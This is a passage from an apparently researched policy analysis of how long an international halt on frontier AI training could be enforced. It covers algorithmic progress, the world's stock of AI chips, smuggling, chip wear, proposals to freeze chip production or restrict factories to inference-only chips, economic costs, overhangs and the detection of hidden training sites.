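These objections make a sudden discovery unlikely in the next few years. They are weaker over a halt of thirty or fifty years, because only one person would need to have the idea, and small experiments would get easier to run. The size of the risk is mostly guesswork, since no one has built the algorithm or shown that it exists.

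The risk is awkward for advocates of brain emulation, because their own research might reveal how the brain learns. Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a push towards emulation could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Neuromorphic AI requires only part of the knowledge that emulation does, so it might come first, and it would lack the human motives that make emulation attractive. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser had raised the same concern in their report on a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit.

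Emulation research is riskier when it works out the rules by which brain cells learn than when it maps how they connect. A wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change with experience, and the maps of the worm and the fruit fly haven't given anyone a better way to train AI. An emulated person would need the learning rules to form new memories, and anyone building Byrnes's algorithm would need them too. Byrnes expects that once someone understood the main idea, researchers would quickly find the details in the vast existing literature on the brain.

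A government could allow scanning while guarding research on learning rules. This would reduce the risk for a while, but emulation researchers would eventually need both.

### A plausible range

No one has measured algorithmic progress under a halt, so any estimate must combine evidence from before a halt with a judgement about enforcement. As in the earlier illustration, the table assumes that a dangerous run takes 10²⁵ FLOP when the halt begins. It shows how long it would be until such a run takes only 10²² FLOP and needs no approval.

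| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Assumption | Years from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Nearly everyone obeys a ban on research, AI systems add little, and no major new method appears | 72 |
| 1.3 | Progress matches the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues infer at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 |
| 1.6 | Progress matches what Patel and Han measured in small models | 15 |
| 1.9 | Progress matches Forethought's estimate for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so another advance like the transformer appears | 11 |
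| 3 | AI researchers make up for the lost people and compute | 6 |

A range of 1.1 to 3 seems reasonable. The low end assumes that a strict ban slows progress to about a fifth of the pace that Patel and Han measured, on a log scale. The high end is the central historical estimate, and progress could exceed it if a government ran AI researchers in a large secret data centre. If research is restricted and AI systems are kept under some control, 1.2 to 1.6 looks most likely, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

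Even the middle of the range is too fast for most long halts. Governments would have to hold algorithmic progress below 26% a year to keep a dangerous training run above 10²² FLOP for thirty years, and below 15% a year to keep it there for fifty. These averages don't account for a brain-like algorithm, which could cut the compute needed by several powers of ten in a single year after decades of little change.

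## Could the chips already in the world be brought under control?

A violator needs chips as well as methods, and companies have already sold many, with no common register of where they went. Governments would have to find these chips and put them where inspectors could watch them. Any they missed would matter more each year, as a dangerous training run needed fewer chips.

### Who has the chips

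*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI, took the figure from Epoch AI. It almost certainly measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) equates 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. Inspectors have to count physical chips, and that number could be different. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, while many older chips count as less than one.

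Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from such companies. Chinese firms had legally acquired about 1.12 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories.

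Many of these smaller owners are easy to identify, such as CoreWeave, an AI cloud company with 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the stock to particular sites, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources. A government that could demand sales records and delivery addresses should do much better.

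The count is also out of date, since it describes the end of 2025. The stock had tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page last updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate through 2026, they added some 33 million H100-equivalents and brought the total to roughly 50 million. Google's chip supplier Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in the third quarter. All these totals are uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, and the correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as China's whole legal stock.

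### Gaming cards

The 20.2 million excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can also train AI models. Nobody has an exact count of them. Nvidia has claimed that more than 100 million of its RTX cards, which include circuits for AI, are in use. The RTX 4060, a common recent model, performs about 30 trillion operations a second at the precision usual in training, or 3% of what an H100 does. If that card is typical, then

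100 million cards × 0.03 = 3 million H100-equivalents

This is about 15% of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, but the threat is much smaller than that share implies. An RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with an H100's 80. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one card can hold the working data for a model with about 500 million parameters. A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would need more than 800 such cards just to store that data.

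The cards are also in millions of separate homes, and computers that train a model together must keep exchanging updates. For a small model with a billion adjustable numbers, each full exchange is about 2 gigabytes. H100s in the same server can send that in under a hundredth of a second, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second takes 13 minutes. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often, which is why the MIRI draft treaty would restrict research on training across many small sites.

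A single violator could instead buy gaming cards and put them in one building, as cryptocurrency miners used to do. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size earlier sections assume for a dangerous run, would take about 770 H100s or 26,000 RTX 4060s a year. The gaming cards would draw about 3 megawatts, over five times as much as the H100s. The most powerful gaming cards are more worrying. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and about a sixth of an H100's speed, and the United States restricted its sale to China in 2023.

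The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover a large collection of gaming cards, because it limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster to that of sixteen H100s, as well as limiting its speed. 161 RTX 4060s or 54 RTX 4090s in one place would need monitoring, even though their combined speed is well below the speed limit. Governments could therefore leave ordinary gamers alone and watch for bulk purchases, at least until a few cards were enough for a dangerous training run.

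### How to gather the chips in

Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft would move existing chips into monitored sites. One objection is that old chips will soon be a small part of the world's computing power because sales are growing so fast. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also think inspectors need physical access, because nobody can reliably check from a distance how today's chips are used. Chips that could securely report their own use might make it unnecessary to gather them, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take two to five years to develop, and then more time to replace or refit the old ones.

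First, every owner of a cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents must report it to the national authorities. The authorities send the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Investigators compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. They start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could finish a forbidden training run soonest.

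| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by | What happens to the chips | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Usually stay where they are | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Stay if the site can be secured | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | Move to a secured site | 4 months |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Move to a secured site | 2 years |

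The times in the last column use Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions about training speed. The timetable conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives members 120 days to collect every cluster above sixteen. Two years is probably the more realistic deadline for the smallest clusters.

Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now, or sell them to the government. Scher and colleagues think compensation would be most useful for clusters of 100 or fewer chips. Subsidised electricity might persuade other owners to move their chips. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or about $31,000 each, buying all 3.36 million H100-equivalents that smaller owners held at the end of 2025 would cost about $105 billion. Governments would need to buy only some of them, and newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

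Chips could be stolen while being moved, so members would have to announce each transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors could travel with the shipment, and could also demand to see undeclared sites. A large data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so the main difficulty is getting in. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open military data centres, and that some may stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Even a state that complied would have trouble proving it to a rival.

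The draft treats a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and then repair or resell them. It doesn't require the destruction of working chips, because people would still use them to run existing models. This is a serious weakness, because a country that seized 100,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory and expelled the inspectors could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in little more than a day, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the risk of leaving the chips intact to keep the benefits of current AI. The case for destruction is stronger in a halt of several decades, since members would have many more opportunities to leave.

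### What a 1% shortfall would leave

Suppose governments gathered in 99% of the stock at the end of 2025. The missing 1% would be 202,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year for each H100, the missing chips could perform

202,000 × 1.3 × 10²² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

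That is enough for about 260 training runs a year of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or 2,600 at the draft treaty's top limit. With the larger stock of late 2026, a 1% shortfall would leave about two and a half times as much computing power.

To prevent the missing chips from completing even one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP a year, governments would have to miss fewer than 770 H100-equivalents, which means finding 99.996% of the stock. No authority is likely to manage that for objects the size of a large book. But governments could miss more chips than that if the chips were scattered, because scattered chips are much less useful than concentrated ones. If 1% of the stock were missing in separate lots of sixteen, there would be over 12,000 lots, and each would take about fifty years to complete such a run. An owner who wanted to finish within a year would have to assemble nearly fifty lots in one place or link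 them over a network.

Consolidation can therefore work at first even if it misses many chips, provided that those chips stay dispersed. Whether they do depends partly on how small a site inspectors can detect and partly on whether governments can stop an illegal trade in chips. There is some evidence on the second question.

### Smuggling under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing power.

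Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to a lawful buyer. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raises that to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gives about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is detected, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

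Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of hardware to a front company, which passed most of it on to China. The indictment specifically traces $510 million worth to China, within about two months of 2025. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established where the other 50,000 or so went, and some or all of them may never have reached China.

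Inspections by the seller did not always prevent diversion. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted. Customs records suggest further diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

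This record is discouraging for any plan to find 99% of the chips, since about 3% of the world total leaked into one country. Smuggled chips are also the most likely to lack the sales records investigators would depend on. During a halt, unmonitored chips would be scarcer and worth more to a violator, so smugglers could charge higher prices.

The export controls were a weak test of a treaty in one respect, though, because China had no reason to help enforce them. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertised openly enough for Wall Street Journal reporters to identify more than 70 and speak to 25. Chinese police could presumably find most of those dealers, and many of their customers, if Beijing wanted them to. The smuggling evidence therefore suggests that a halt could recover most chips from private owners in countries that cooperate, but could do little about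 a government that keeps some for itself. If China secretly kept the 660,000, it could do more than 800 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

### Would the leftover chips wear out?

If governments stopped all leaks from new production, the uncontrolled stock could only shrink. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts between three and six years. At that rate, a hidden stock would be almost gone within ten years. But the figure describes how long companies have kept their chips, and companies often replace working chips for economic reasons.

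Data centres have limited space and power, so an owner who can buy new chips may lose money by keeping old ones. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, so after six years a new chip does about 7.5 times as much work for the same electricity. A violator who can't buy new chips doesn't have this reason to retire old ones, which are cheap to run. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $1,200 a year.

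Physical failure is slower. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent failure may have been lower. But the chips were nearly new, and decades of heating and cooling would weaken their connections.

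The table starts with 202,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that a constant share fails each year.

| Share failing each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 165,000 | 135,000 | 110,000 |
| 5% | 121,000 | 72,000 | 43,000 |
| 9% | 79,000 | 31,000 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 22,000 | 2,300 | 250 |

Even if a fifth of the chips failed every year, those left after twenty years could still do three 10²⁵ FLOP training runs a year. An owner could make the stock last longer by keeping some chips switched off as spares and taking parts from broken ones. But failure rates could rise steeply with age, and nobody has run a large stock of modern AI chips for twenty years. Supporters of a halt can reasonably hope that wear would eventually eliminate small private hoards, whose owners lack spares and repair skills, but they can't count on it to eliminate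 a state's large reserve.

Algorithmic progress works against the effect of wear. If a share f of the chips fails each year, and better methods reduce the compute a dangerous run needs by a factor of a, then

runs possible per year after t years = runs possible at the start × [(1 − f) × a]^t

If 9% of chips fail each year, the failures almost exactly offset progress when a is 1.1, the slowest pace considered in the previous section. After two decades, the leftover stock could do nearly six times as many dangerous runs per year as at the start if a is 1.2, and about 1,800 times as many if a is 1.6. To prevent any increase, 17% of chips would have to fail each year at 1.2, and 38% at 1.6.

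## Would freezing progress in chips make a halt last longer?

As chips wear out, a hidden stock shrinks only if nobody can replace them. Several proposals would therefore restrict chip factories as well as data centres. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, treats more and better chips as one of three sources of progress to stop, along with longer training runs and improved algorithms. How much longer a chip freeze would make a halt last depends partly on which chips it covers, but mostly on how much algorithms improve in the meantime.

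### Four kinds of freeze

Governments could stop the move to manufacturing processes that fit more, smaller transistors on a chip. Factories could still make any number of chips with existing processes, and designers could still make large improvements to chip designs. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the company's chips had become a thousand times faster at inference in about ten years, and that better manufacturing accounted for only a factor of 2.5. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, and circuits that do more work per instruction contributed a factor of 12.5. Some of these gains can't be repeated, since the newest chips already use numbers only four bits long.

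A cap on chip production would limit how many chips exist without making them worse. It would also limit how many escape control. If 1% of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents produced in 2026 escaped, that would be 330,000, more than if 1% of the entire 2025 stock went uncollected. The MIRI draft treaty allows for a cap. Barnett suggests the milder step of tracking production closely enough that only monitored data centres receive new chips.

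Another possibility is to stop making chips that can train large models but keep making chips that can only run them. More than two dozen researchers proposed this in October 2026 under the name "hardwired pause".

The broadest measure would end production of all advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible but reserve it for the worst case. It would stop the supply of new phones and laptops, so even people who want a drastic freeze usually ask for less. Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, would end production only of AI accelerators meant for data centres.

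Exempting consumer chips from a freeze makes sense in a short halt but would undermine a long one. If gaming cards kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, in about 19 years a card at the price of today's RTX 4060 would be faster than sixteen H100s. A single home computer would then exceed the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. A thirty-year freeze would therefore have to include gaming cards or stop the manufacturing improvements that make them faster.

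### The supply chain

Governments could consider these measures because very few companies can make advanced chips. Factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the hardwired pause report, say in Mint that each machine ships in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss.

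The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It also dominates the packaging step that mounts an AI processor beside its memory. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory, stacks chips to deliver data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.

Buyers can't bypass these suppliers with money alone. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects ASML to be the tightest constraint on AI computing by 2030, even though the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A leading chip factory costs over $20 billion and takes years to build, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build one secretly today.

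Secret production in a known factory is a more realistic danger. Suppose a violator makes chips that each run a third as fast as an H100, and gets 15 working chips from each wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print them. Matching 770 H100s, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a year, would take about 150 wafers. A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so inspectors would have to account for individual wafers and check what the factory prints on them. They would need similar access to the memory makers.

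China is the main challenge to this concentration. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines there, so Chinese factories use older equipment and print the finest layers in several passes. A June 2024 report cited in PauseAI's *Building the pause button* found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make 5-nanometre chips this way and was already producing 7-nanometre AI chips, though with low yields. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

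Fithian told Nautilus in late 2026 that China could build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needed foreign components and wasn't close to making everything itself. If China joined a freeze, its factories would add a few large sites to inspect. If it stayed out, Fithian thinks the other countries could slow its progress a lot but probably couldn't stop it. Even if China joined, a complete domestic supply chain would weaken the treaty, because China could leave without losing access to equipment and parts.

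ASML's dominance may not last for decades. Canon sells machines that stamp patterns onto wafers instead of printing them with light, and the American start-up Substrate is developing X-ray lithography. Neither has replaced ASML's EUV machines in making leading AI processors. A freeze would remove much of the profit that attracts such rivals. But export controls have given China a strong reason to look for alternatives, and a treaty could give the same reason to any country that doubted the treaty would last. Inspectors would have to follow research on chipmaking equipment as well as the machines in use.

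### How the hardwired pause would work

The hardwired pause would keep chip factories open but switch them from training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells to data centres, to inference-only chips. To train a model, a chip has to work backwards from the model's errors and change its adjustable numbers (its weights), whereas running a finished model only requires reading them. Holliday explains that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that designers could also prevent it from running any model that regulators hadn't approved.

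In the strictest version, the factory builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. The start-up Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it with an older 6-nanometre process. If all permitted chips worked this way, inspectors could treat any order of high-bandwidth memory for AI as suspicious.

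One HC1 holds 8 billion weights, so a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips at the same density. Owners also have to buy new chips whenever they want a new model. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say this limits the appeal of such chips today, when companies replace their models often, but would matter much less if nobody were allowed to train a better one. The HC1 does have some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. Someone would have to train the adapters on other hardware, but a treaty would still need rules for them, since further training can make an existing model more dangerous.

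Most other inference hardware could not simply take over. *Tools For The Job* describes how chip companies have begun to split inference into two jobs. A compute-heavy chip processes the whole prompt at once, and a chip with very fast memory then generates the answer one token at a time. The systems from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon still use general-purpose accelerators for the first job, and those accelerators can also train models. Engineers would need to design a restricted replacement for them or make hardwired chips large and cheap enough to do both jobs.

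Existing chips would remain a problem until then. The plan would start with registering them. Fithian expects paper trails to help, because a business that hides a $10 million computer purchase from the tax authorities gives up a large deduction. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes that he and his co-authors think governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. That is optimistic, because smugglers have probably taken many chips to China, and some would be missed even if Beijing helped to find them.

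Until inference-only chips were available in large numbers, inspectors would check that registered chips weren't training forbidden models. Owners would then phase out the old chips. If the new chips provided as much computing power each year as the factories delivered in 2026, replacing the stock of roughly 50 million H100-equivalents would take about eighteen months, plus the time needed to design the chips and prepare the factories. A few training-capable chips could stay in "scientific preserves", sites under international control where researchers would declare their work and carry it out openly.

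Inference-only chips would fix a weakness of the MIRI draft treaty, under which a government could seize the chips on its territory and start training at once. A government that seized inference-only chips would gain a great deal of access to existing models, but it would still have to obtain or build hardware to train a new one.

### Why its authors expect a decade

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think the halt could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They base this mainly on the size of today's frontier training runs. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. A violator who wanted to go well beyond it would have to hide hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, or convince inspectors that the chips were only running inference. Fithian adds that all of China has less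 AI hardware than OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows how slowly algorithms would have to improve for the plan to last a decade. If Astra's chips had each been only as fast as an H100, five months of training on 100,000 of them would have taken about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a dangerous run is ten times larger, and a violator gathers 0.1% of the 2025 chip stock, about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The run would take 21 years at first. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.35 a year, the violator could finish the run in one year if it started after a decade. If they improved threefold a year, the violator would reach that point in less than three years. If the violator instead had 0.1% of the larger stock of late 2026, the plan would last a decade only if algorithms improved by a factor of no more than about 1.24 a year.

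The calculation also holds only if dangerous models require far more training compute than existing ones. If a dangerous run took only 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the earlier illustrations, those 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete 26 such runs in the first year. The plan therefore suits people who think current models are safe enough but fear much larger ones. The MIRI draft treaty sets a far lower limit, so it has to guard against much smaller violations.

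The plan could also speed up the algorithmic progress that threatens it, by making inference cheap and plentiful for AI systems that do research. Someone with a few hidden training-capable chips could then test the ideas those systems produce. Regulators could refuse to approve models that are good at AI research, but those models are also likely to be among the most useful for ordinary programming and science.

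The report also acknowledges that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for such a long agreement, that a poor count of existing chips could undermine it, and that the companies whose models won approval could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. Critics of AI slowdowns had warned of monopoly before the report came out. David Bellamy, a research scientist at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, said in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Hardwired chips could make this worse, since a customer whose chips contained one company's model would have to replace them to switch to a competitor.

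Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. He and his co-authors only studied a plan in which the United States and China both want to stop, provided each can check on the other, though he says the United States could go first for a time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some support for going first. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American companies. Limiting American companies' compute would therefore shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, especially with China short of chips. A lead of that size could protect a brief unilateral freeze, but not one lasting ten years.

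### How many years a freeze would add

The earlier formula for the cost of a dangerous run multiplies the yearly gains from algorithms and hardware, so it can be used to show how a chip freeze interacts with research restrictions. A complete freeze sets the hardware factor to 1. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table shows how long the cost of a run takes to fall from $1 billion to $100,000.

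| Algorithms improve each year by a factor of | Years if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Years if hardware is frozen | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 18 | 50 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 97 | 75 |

Freezing progress in chips would make a halt last much longer only if governments also slowed research on algorithms. When algorithms improve threefold a year, they cause most of the fall in cost, so freezing hardware adds only two years. When they improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, hardware accounts for about two thirds of the fall on a log scale, and the same freeze adds more than three decades. Slowing algorithmic progress from the first rate to the second while chips keep improving extends the halt from 6.4 years to 18, which is still too short for most advocates of brain emulation. A long halt would therefore need both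 measures.

The fifty-year figure also rests on the optimistic assumption that research controls hold algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the low end of the earlier estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 under a halt. At 1.6, even a perfect chip freeze would make the halt last only about twenty years.

Small gaps in the freeze would matter a lot over such periods. If better designs still improved hardware by 10% a year, the fifty years would shrink to 33. Prices could also fall without any technical progress. Nvidia has recently kept about three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so competition could in principle reduce its prices by up to a factor of four. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, a fourfold price cut would shorten the fifty years by nearly eight.

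Ending chip production would make unmonitored chips scarce, which could raise their price. If the price rose by 10% a year, the cost of a training run would take more than a century to fall to $100,000. But higher prices would only hinder violators who have to buy chips. For a government that had already hidden enough of them, better algorithms and the rate at which its chips failed would matter much more than the market price.

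### The economic cost

Advocates of the strictest freezes expect them to be very expensive. Knaan Harpaz estimates that stopping data-centre accelerators would cost trillions of dollars, and notes that weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing also rely on these chips. In early 2026, seven AI-dependent technology companies made up 34% of the value of the S&P 500, and AI investment had provided between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025. Harpaz wants to act soon because he expects the cost to keep rising, though one reader replied that this wasn't obvious.

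An investor's model, *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), estimates that a halt to AI development would lower the S&P 500 by 27.8% and groups of AI companies by 34% to 69%. The method is less precise than the 27.8% figure implies. The author calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary and says the most controversial is that AI's power will surprise markets and voters, mainly in 2027.

Krueger says the hardwired pause could avoid "tanking the U.S. economy". It would do less damage than closing factories, since chipmakers would still have products to sell and other businesses could keep finding uses for existing models. But current share prices also reflect expectations of better models and ever-larger data centres. Shares would lose much of that value as soon as investors believed the freeze would last, and governments would have to withstand the reaction years before anyone could tell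 whether the halt had worked.

### Computing power for emulation

Some people want a halt to last until brain emulation arrives, but a chip freeze might delay emulation. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a simple model of each nerve cell's signals were enough, and about 10²² if the emulation had to reproduce the cells' electrical behaviour in detail. Even with the chips running at full speed, this would require a thousand H100s in the first case and ten million in the second.

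At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, the chips would cost $26 million for the simple emulation and $260 billion for the detailed one. If price-performance kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, chips for the detailed emulation would cost about $11 million after thirty years. Under a complete freeze they would still cost $260 billion, so only a very rich government could afford one. Better simulation software might reduce the cost, but nobody knows by how much.

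Hardwired chips would be a poor substitute, because their fixed weights couldn't change as an emulated person formed new memories. A scientific preserve could provide ordinary chips, but one with ten million H100s could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 40 minutes. It would be among the most dangerous sites in the world if its host country seized it. Engineers could try to design chips that simulate nerve cells efficiently but train language models badly, but those chips might also suit the low-compute, brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects someone to find.

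### What happens when the freeze ends

A halt that limits training but lets chips improve would create an overhang, unused potential that developers could exploit as soon as the rules were lifted. If the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would be about 24,000 times greater after thirty years. A chip freeze would prevent that growth. Training methods would still improve, but at a factor of 1.2 a year they would make training only about 240 times more efficient over the same period.

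Unused computing power could be dangerous during the halt as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. If both sides' computing power keeps growing, a country that secretly resumes training will catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the other will have less time to respond. Freezing progress in chips would give the other country more warning.

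Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs. These were cases where an outside event interrupted a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then jumped back towards the old trend. His best example was the land speed record, which stood still after 1939 because of the Second World War and rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Aircraft makers had developed jet engines in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but stalled again just short of the earlier trend.

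Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He couldn't find good data on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it. He gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban all at once. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field and may be slow to return. Progress in an input also slows if the ban removes one of its largest customers, as a ban on AI probably would for chips. He still thinks an overhang is plausible for AI but doesn't think people should expect one by default.

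A reader of Heninger's post replied that AI may be different. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so a ban stops the work that improves them. If AI is limited mainly by computing power, chips could keep getting cheaper during a halt, and developers could use them as soon as it ended. The land speed record also had little economic or military value, whereas governments and companies would compete hard to be first with advanced AI. Heninger's search is good evidence that interrupted technologies don't always make up lost progress quickly, but it included few cases much like AI.

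Catching up quickly might even be safer sometimes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that stops for a year while its computing power continues to grow. When it resumes, it moves faster through the later stages, so it spends less time exposed to dangerous systems. Stopping at the beginning adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the wait but lowers it by 0.201 afterwards. Stopping after about the thirteenth month increases the total risk, because the developer then holds a more dangerous system while it waits. These results assume that moving twice as fast only doubles the risk at any given moment. If mistakes made in haste raise the risk by more than that, catching up quickly could increase the total risk.

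Knaan Harpaz's simpler answer is to lift a chip freeze gradually. Governments that control the supply could release a few more chips each year and stop if something went wrong. This could work well if the members agreed to end the halt together, but it would do little if a major power withdrew, because the others would have a strong reason to restart production as fast as they could.

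## How much surveillance would it take to find small training projects?

Governments that froze chip production and collected most existing chips would still have to find undeclared training sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a site can get before each method of enforcement stops working, a size they call the enforcement breaking point. They conclude that governments can usually find a site that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the odds of detection fall sharply below that. How much surveillance a long halt needs therefore depends on how soon a dangerous training run fits into a smaller site.

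### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing forbidden training at monitored sites, making sure all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. They expect finding those existing chips to become impossible before the other two do.

At a monitored site, inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off. Better algorithms do little to weaken this monitoring, because inspectors track each chip individually. More sites would come under the rules, though, so enforcement would cost more.

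New chips come from so few factories that governments could stop production at any plant whose output inspectors couldn't track. If dangerous training runs became small enough, a violator might be able to do one with cruder chips from a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the training site it supplied.

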